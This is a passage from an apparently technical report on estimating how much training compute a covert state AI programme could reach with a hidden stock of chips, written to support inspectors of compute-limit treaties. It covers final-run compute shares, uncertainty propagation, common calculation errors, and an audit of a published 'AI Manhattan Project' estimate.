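| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 | 18% | chip-hours | Morrison and colleagues |
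| Kyutai, Moshi | under 4% | chip-hours | López-Rauhut and colleagues |

Denain and Wu warn that their figures are shares of spending and that final runs' shares of FLOP are probably higher, because experiments use chips less efficiently. Spending is the better basis for the formula because a rented chip costs the same per hour whatever it does, so a share of spending is roughly a share of chip-hours. U already accounts for how efficiently the final run uses its hours.

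Older estimates of the final run's share were much higher. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) put total development compute at 1.2 to 4 times the final run, with a median of 2.2, so the final run's share was 25% to 83%, with a median of 45%. The evidence came from GPT-3, BLOOM and OPT-175B, language models from 2020 to 2022. Longer post-training explains some of the fall since then. Epoch AI also points out that companies' total compute has kept growing while the growth of single runs has slowed.

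These shares exclude the compute that serves users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) has the newest figure for OpenAI, a roughly even split between R&D and inference in 2025. For the other companies, the table uses an Epoch AI breakdown of company spending and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Company | Period | R&D share of compute spending |
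| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | about 74% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | about 60% |
| Anthropic | first half of 2026 | at least 66%, including its own use of its models |
| MiniMax | first nine months of 2025 | 79% |
| Z.ai | first half of 2025 | 95% |

If final runs still took 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, they took about 5% of all its compute. Anthropic's filing does not separate final runs from other research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that in 2027 a leading company will use about 20% of its compute for training runs, 35% for experiments and 20% for generating data.

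### The DeepSeek misunderstanding

The $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3 covers much less than the cost of developing the model, though many commentators took it to be that cost early in 2025. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) called it a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) adds up 2.664 million H800-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the model to longer passages and 5,000 for post-training, and multiplies the total by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It states that the sum excludes earlier research and ablation experiments.

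The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, therefore does not accuse DeepSeek of deception. In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, CSIS says the figure omits the hundreds of experiments before the final run, the post-training and the compute for running the model. CSIS is wrong about post-training, since the total includes 5,000 hours for it. But the total does not include the reinforcement learning that later turned V3 into the reasoning model R1.

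CSIS also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, owned at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 10,000 A100s and 30,000 H20s. By 16-bit speed, that is about 28,000 H100e. DeepSeek-V3 trained for under two months on 2,048 H800s, about 7% of the stock by that measure. Its chip-hours were about 1% of what the stock could supply in a year.

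An inspector who knew only the chip count and assumed a year at 30% utilization with S = 1 would have calculated 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, almost 80 times what DeepSeek-V3 took. High-Flyer also used chips for its trading business, and some of the stock may have arrived after the run. But even if only a quarter of the chips had been available, an estimate based on that quarter would still have been about 20 times too high.

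### Why a covert programme might concentrate its compute

Serving customers took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, but a hidden programme has no customers. It also doesn't need a range of products. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 included a video generator and several small models, whereas a state trying to break a treaty may want a single strong model.

Denain and Wu expect companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can copy others, by reading publications, analysing competitors' models or training on those models' output. MiniMax fits this expectation, since its share is the highest of the three and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai does not fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error margins, so they cannot show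 whether the expectation is right.

Moshi is more informative because one team did both kinds of work. For the language model at its core, which followed a well-known recipe, the total compute was about 6.5 times that of the final run. For the novel speech model, it was about 40 times. Following the recipe raised the final run's share of the compute from 2.5% to 15%, which still left 85% outside the final run.

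A treaty might leave some of the testing legal. Under the MIRI proposal by Scher and colleagues, runs below 10^22 FLOP need no advance approval, so a state could do small experiments on declared chips and keep the hidden ones for the main run. However, the proposal would also restrict dangerous AI research, which could cover those experiments.

### Why it might need more for tests

Companies can rent extra chips. MiniMax rents all its R&D compute, Z.ai rents most of it, and OpenAI owned very little in 2024. A hidden programme that rented chips would create records outside its control, so it has to run most of its larger tests on its hidden chips.

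A failed run also does more damage to a hidden programme, because starting again gives others more time to discover it. If an 11-month run produces a useless model and has to be repeated, the programme's chance of staying hidden to the end falls from 53% to 28%, assuming a 50% chance of discovery each year. This is a strong reason to rehearse at smaller scale first, especially with mixed chips or with Huawei's Ascends, on which DeepSeek could not complete a run.

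Rehearsals need not take most of the compute. Five rehearsals at a tenth of the final size use half as much compute as the final run, so the final run's share, S, is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 67%. Companies have much lower shares mainly because they also use compute to search for better methods. A covert programme would do the same if it thought the search was worthwhile. Cutting its share from 80% to 40% halves the final run, but the extra experiments make up for this if they at least double what each operation achieves. A low share therefore doesn't imply a weak model.

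For a programme that mostly follows published methods, 30% is a reasonable central value, close to the 31.5% of pre-training hours that Olmo 3 used for its final runs. The range should run from 10%, the share of OpenAI's R&D that went to final training, to 80%, for a state that does a little testing and then puts nearly all its compute into one run. Only argument and models from 2022 or earlier support the upper half of this range, and no recent developer in the table came near it.

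### The effect on a fixed stock

The next table applies four shares to 100,000 H100s, which together perform 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at 30% utilization with no loss from splitting. The last column gives the number of H100s needed to reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in one run within the year.

| Share to the final run | FLOP in the final run | Compared with Llama 3.1-405B | H100s needed to reach 10^24 FLOP |
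| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9.4 × 10^25 | 2.5 times | 1,070 |
| 30% | 2.8 × 10^26 | 7 times | 360 |
| 50% | 4.7 × 10^26 | 12 times | 210 |
| 80% | 7.5 × 10^26 | 20 times | 130 |

S and T have to cover the same period. If a programme tests for six months and then puts every chip into a six-month final run, either T = 12 months and S = 50%, or T = 6 months and S = 100%. Combining T = 6 months with S = 50% would subtract the tests twice. A programme can also be discovered while it is testing, so one that plans to operate for 11 months has to fit its tests into those months.

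### Thresholds and rivals

MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP applies to each training run separately, so comparing an estimate with it requires S, the share of the year's compute that goes into the final run. In a year, 100,000 H100s could train a thousand models with about 9 × 10^23 FLOP each, all under the ceiling, though each would still need approval. With this stock, the final run stays under the ceiling only if S is below about 0.1%, and even a test run 1% the size of a final run with a 30% share would exceed it. S matters more for small stocks. With 500 H100s, the year's total is 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, but a final run with a 10% share would be less than half the ceiling.

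An inspector who only needs to know whether a banned run was possible should set S to 1.

Comparing a hidden programme with a rival's whole programme does not require S, because the comparison covers all the compute each side has. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100e is about 6% of the median estimate for OpenAI.

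Comparing only final runs would hide the gap in total compute. If the hidden programme put 80% of its chips into one run, the run would use 80,000 H100e. If OpenAI's final runs took 5% of its compute, they would use about 87,000. The runs would be almost the same size, but OpenAI would have more than 1.6 million H100e left for experiments and users, while the hidden programme would have 20,000.

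## A complete estimate and the errors that distort it

A hidden stock of 100,000 H100s could put about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP into one model in a year, under assumptions that slightly favour the programme. Multiplying the number of chips by their data-sheet speed and the length of a year gives 14 times as much. Published estimates often fall between these two figures because they leave out a correction or apply one twice.

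### One hundred thousand H100s for a year

The naive figure takes the H100's dense 8-bit peak and assumes that every chip reaches it all year:

100,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

Each row of the table adds one correction to the row above.

| Step | Multiply by | Result (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8-bit peak, all chips, full use | – | 6.2 × 10^27 |
| 16-bit peak instead | 0.5 | 3.1 × 10^27 |
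| 85% of the chips running | 0.85 | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| 35% run-average utilization | 0.35 | 9.3 × 10^26 |
| 3% average loss to attrition | 0.97 | 9.0 × 10^26 |
| Half the compute given to one run | 0.5 | 4.5 × 10^26 |
| If the run loses 20% to splitting | 0.8 | 3.6 × 10^26 |

The corrections before the last row multiply to 0.072, or about a fourteenth. The resulting estimate is 12 times the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B and 450 times MIRI's ceiling.

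The switch to the 16-bit peak applies even if the programme trains in 8-bit, because the 35% is a share of the 16-bit peak. The 85% accounts for chips without a server or electricity, but not for chips idle after a fault, which the run-average utilization already covers. An average loss of 3% over a year corresponds to about 6% of the chips failing permanently in that year.

Two of these inputs, utilization and the share that reaches one run, have lower central values in earlier sections, at 30% each. With those values and a 20% loss from splitting, the estimate falls to 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, less than half the figure in the table.

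### The same calculation for smuggled chips

The next table shows how the result changes with the chip count. It applies the same corrections to the low end, median and high end of Epoch AI's range for the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

| Stock | No loss from splitting | 20% loss | 45% loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 H100s | 4.5 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 290,000 H100e | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 7.2 × 10^26 |
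| 660,000 H100e | 3.0 × 10^27 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 1.6 million H100e | 7.2 × 10^27 | 5.8 × 10^27 | 4.0 × 10^27 |

These rows assume that one programme held all the chips. Multiplying H100e by 989 TFLOP/s works for this stock, which is mostly A100s, H100s, H200s and Blackwells.

The last row also needs a lot of electricity. At Colossus's 1.5 kW per H100, 85% of 1.6 million would draw about 2,000 MW, nearly seven times as much as Colossus. Newer chips would need less.

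### How uncertainties combine

The errors multiply, so an inspector who sets all six factors 20% too high gets an estimate 1.2^6 ≈ 3 times the true value.

The simplest way to get a range is to multiply all the low ends together and then all the high ends. For the 100,000 H100s and the input ranges below, this gives 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, a hundredfold spread. This range is too wide because reaching either end would require every input to be at its low end, or every input to be at its high end, at the same time. *Making better estimates with scarce information*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the product of two 5th percentiles is rarer than a 5th percentile. If the five inputs are independent, the chance that the true figure is below 1.1 × 10^25 is about one in 400.

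Working on a logarithmic scale gives a better range. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and the variances of independent quantities add. The steps are:

1. Divide the high end of each range by its low end and take the natural logarithm.
2. Square these logarithms, add them up and take the square root.
3. Raise e to that number to get the spread of the result, its high end divided by its low end.

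| Input | Range | High ÷ low | Logarithm | Share of the total variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of compute given to one run | 10–80% | 8 | 2.08 | 61% |
| Run-average utilization | 10–45% | 4.5 | 1.50 | 32% |
| Compute left after splitting | 55–100% | 1.8 | 0.60 | 5% |
| Chips running | 70–100% | 1.4 | 0.36 | 2% |
| Chips surviving, averaged over the year | 96–100% | 1.04 | 0.04 | under 0.1% |

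For these ranges,

√(2.08² + 1.50² + 0.60² + 0.36² + 0.04²) ≈ 2.66, and e^2.66 ≈ 14.

On a logarithmic scale, the middle of each range is the square root of low × high. Multiplying these middles gives a median of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The 90% interval runs from 3.0 × 10^25 to 4.3 × 10^26. The calculation is exact if each input follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) and each range holds 90% of the probability.

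The worked case's 4.5 × 10^26 is just above the top of this interval because it assumes no loss from splitting and uses values for utilization and share that are well above the middle of their ranges. The central values give 1.9 × 10^26, which is also higher than the median, because the ranges extend by a larger factor below their central values than above them. Utilization, for example, has a central value of 30% and a range of 10% to 45%.

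### Random sampling

Monte Carlo simulation, the method behind the smuggling estimates, can handle such lopsided ranges directly. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a supplement to the international guide on measurement uncertainty, describes it for any number of inputs and one output. One draw might have 90% of the chips running, 18% utilization, 98% of chips surviving, 70% of the compute left after splitting and 60% of it in one run:

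3.12 × 10^27 × 0.90 × 0.18 × 0.98 × 0.70 × 0.60 ≈ 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

After many draws (ChinaTalk used 200,000), the computer sorts the results, and the values 5% from the bottom and 5% from the top are the ends of the 90% interval. An inspector can give utilization a distribution that peaks at 30% with a long tail towards 10%, which the logarithm shortcut cannot represent.

Sampling also makes it easy to link inputs that tend to go wrong together. A badly run programme would probably have low utilization, many failed runs and a poor network at the same time. Independent draws would then make the interval too narrow, and the true spread would lie between 14-fold and a hundredfold. Epoch AI had the same problem when it divided 2025 into three periods for its resale model. Separate draws for each period let high and low values cancel, which narrowed the range for the year's total too much, so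 Epoch AI multiplied all three by one shared random factor. It took a similar approach to the vendors, who share market conditions but also differ from each other.

### Which inputs matter most

The share of compute that reaches one run accounts for more than half of the variance in the estimate. If an inspector knew that share exactly, the spread would fall from 14-fold to about fivefold, while knowing utilization exactly would reduce it only to ninefold. If at least 70% of the chips are running, knowing the exact number would hardly change the spread.

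*The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* explains that breaking a guess into parts helps only when the parts' combined error is smaller than the error of a direct guess. The share does poorly on this test, so an inspector should leave it out wherever the question allows. To check whether a banned run was possible, the inspector sets S to 1 and L to 0. The 90% interval for the 100,000 H100s is then 2.5 × 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, less than a fivefold spread, and the whole interval is far above MIRI's ceiling.

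The estimate so far holds the chip count fixed. If the count is as uncertain as Epoch AI's smuggling total, which varies 5.5-fold, the spread for one run grows from 14-fold to 24-fold, with an interval of 1.6 × 10^26 to 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP. The share still contributes most of any factor, at 43% of the variance, followed by the chip count at 29% and utilization at 23%. Uncertainty about the chip type would add little. Even for Huawei's Ascend 910B, published 16-bit speeds differ only 1.4-fold, from 280 to 400 TFLOP/s, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025).

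All of these intervals rest on judgement, because nobody has observed a hidden training programme and no data can test the 90% assigned to each input range. For example, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, gives 30% to 50% as the typical utilization for large distributed runs. Using that range would cut the spread for one run from 14-fold to about 9.5-fold and raise the median from 1.1 to 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. But Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models when it studied the growth of training compute, and Reflection's Beam, at 13%, is well below that range.

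For known models, Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction when the developer has published most of the details, ten when some are ambiguous, and 31 when even the hardware and the length of the run are uncertain. GPT-4 is in the last group because its estimate relies on secondhand reports. The interval for the 100,000 H100s is a factor of 3.8 in either direction, close to the band for well-documented models, but only because the example assumes that the number of chips, their type and the length of the run are known. An inspector who claims similar precision for a real hidden project is probably overconfident.

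### Common errors and their size

Mistakes in a calculation can matter as much as uncertainty in its inputs. The table shows how much each mistake changes the result when everything else is right.

| Error | Example | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treating chips as H100e | 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025, counted as H100s | 1.7 times too low |
| Treating H100e as chips | 480,000 H100e multiplied by the speed of a B200 | 2.5 times too high |
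| Mixing number formats | 8-bit peak multiplied by a 16-bit utilization | 2 times too high |
| Using a sparse peak | 3,958 TFLOP/s instead of 1,979 in 8-bit | 2 times too high |
| Using the year-end stock for the whole year | smuggled chips in 2025 | 1.6 times too high |
| Including chips rented abroad | 2.8 million H100e for China instead of 1.8 million | 1.6 times too high |
| Counting acquired chips as running | 85% running, or 60% in the earlier example | 1.2 or 1.7 times too high |
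| Using the 54-day failure log as the length of the run | 50% utilization for Llama 3.1-405B | 1.5 times too high |
| Subtracting downtime twice | run-average utilization reduced by a further 10% | 10% too low |
| Counting the whole programme as one run | a share of 50%, 30% or 10% | 2, 3.3 or 10 times too high |

The number of H100e per smuggled chip varies by year. In Epoch AI's estimates, the 169,000 chips smuggled in 2024 were equivalent to 159,000 H100e, so confusing the two units caused little error. In 2025 smugglers moved many more Blackwells, and 280,000 chips were equivalent to 480,000 H100e. An inspector who applies the 2024 ratio to later years will underestimate the compute.

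Mixing number formats is easy because the peak speeds for different formats often appear together. Nvidia's instructions for benchmarking Llama 3.1-405B list 1,979 TFLOP/s for 8-bit and 989 for 16-bit right after the formula for utilization, so the same measured speed can work out to 40% or 20% utilization, depending on which peak the reader picks. Using a sparse peak makes the error larger. Someone who takes the H100's sparse 8-bit peak and applies a seemingly cautious 50% utilization still gets 1,979 TFLOP/s per chip, the same as the naive figure.

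Two of the errors come from using the wrong stock of chips. Epoch AI's median for smuggled compute rose from 159,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 663,000 a year later. N has to be the average over 2025, which was about 410,000 if the chips arrived at a steady rate. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e for China includes about 1 million that Chinese companies use remotely in data centres abroad, so a search for hardware hidden on Chinese territory should start from about 1.8 million.

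Sales figures also include chips that are not yet running or have been retired, which pushes an estimate of N upwards. Epoch AI's database of chip shipments, *AI Chip Sales*, tries to count chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, but notes that they may take additional time to come online. It also makes no explicit allowance for retired chips.

### The Llama 3.1 error

Llama 3.1-405B is the usual benchmark for utilization, but Meta's published numbers are easy to misread. Meta's model card lists 39.3 million GPU hours for three models: 30.84 million for the 405B version, 7.0 million for the 70B and 1.46 million for the 8B. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, attributed all 39.3 million hours to the 405B model and wrote that pre-training took over 54 days. Those two figures cannot both be right for 16,384 chips, which supply only 21 million GPU hours in 54 days.

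| Chip-hours used | What they are | Implied utilization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21.2 million | 16,384 chips for the 54 days of the failure log | 50% |
| 30.84 million | the 405B model | 35% |
| 39.3 million | all three models | 27% |

A table in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* shows the 54-day mistake. While training ran smoothly, utilization was 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384, and 38% when the passages were very long. The average over the whole run, including the stops, cannot exceed the highest of these, so it cannot be 50%. Multiplying 41% by Meta's effective training time of more than 90% gives at least 37%, close to the 35% from the model card.

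That multiplication is right only for the steady figure. The 35% already includes the stops, so multiplying it by 90% would count them twice and give 31%. The error is proportionally larger for a run with more interruptions. Beam's run average was about 13%, and counting its lost time twice would lower that to 10%.

### Auditing a published estimate

In the Epoch AI newsletter *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how large a training run the United States could attempt by the end of 2027 if the government pooled the country's AI chips. Their headline estimate is 2 × 10^29 FLOP. One of the two calculations behind it assumes 27 million H100e running for 100 days, which gives "around 3e29" (3 × 10^29). It applies the basic formula to a published chip count, so anyone can check it.

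A hundred days are 8.64 million seconds. At the full 16-bit peak, the chips would perform

27 million × 9.89 × 10^14 × 8.64 million ≈ 2.3 × 10^29 FLOP.

Even perfect use of the 16-bit peak therefore falls short of the published figure, which would require 130% of it. Other combinations give the following:

| Peak speed | Utilization | FLOP in 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8-bit | 100% | 4.6 × 10^29 |
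| 8-bit | 65% | 3.0 × 10^29 |
| 8-bit | 40% | 1.8 × 10^29 |
| 16-bit | 35% | 8.1 × 10^28 |
| 16-bit | 30% | 6.9 × 10^28 |

The published figure of "around 3e29" FLOP implies a utilization of 65% of the 8-bit peak, though Berg and Ho do not state a utilization for this calculation. Their other calculation assumes spending of $244 billion a year for three years, matching the Apollo programme's peak share of the US economy. That would buy the equivalent of about 17 million H100s and yield 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. Their note gives every input for this result, including a utilization of 0.4 and a factor of two for 8-bit arithmetic, and the arithmetic is correct. Applying the same assumptions to 27 million H100 equivalents gives 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP, which rounds to the headline of 2 × 10^29. The "around 3e29" figure is about 1.6 times what their own assumptions support.

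Forty per cent of the 8-bit peak is itself too high, as it was in Rahman's simulation, because it equals 80% of the 16-bit peak. Later in 2025, Epoch AI similarly assumed 30% of the 8-bit peak when it estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could train at 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Using 30% of the 16-bit peak would halve that estimate.

Berg and Ho also wrongly apply utilization to their estimate of electricity. They take 10,200 W for a server with eight H100s, add 10% for cooling and other overheads, multiply by the utilization of 0.4 and allow for chips becoming more efficient each year, which gives 7.4 GW for the whole project. But a chip running at 40% of its peak speed draws much more than 40% of its peak power. Without the utilization factor, the project would need up to 18.5 GW. They argue that electricity would not hold the project back because 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity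 is planned for 2027, but that is less than half of 18.5 GW.

The estimate also assumes that all 27 million chips are installed and work on a single run, in effect setting S to 1 for 100 days. Berg and Ho acknowledge that scaling up so far would normally require experiments and trial runs first. Correcting only the utilization, to 30% of the 16-bit peak, reduces the run to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP, or roughly 3,300 times the compute of GPT-4 instead of the 10,000 times they claim. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so this correction removes about eight months from the two years by which they expect such a project to speed up scaling.
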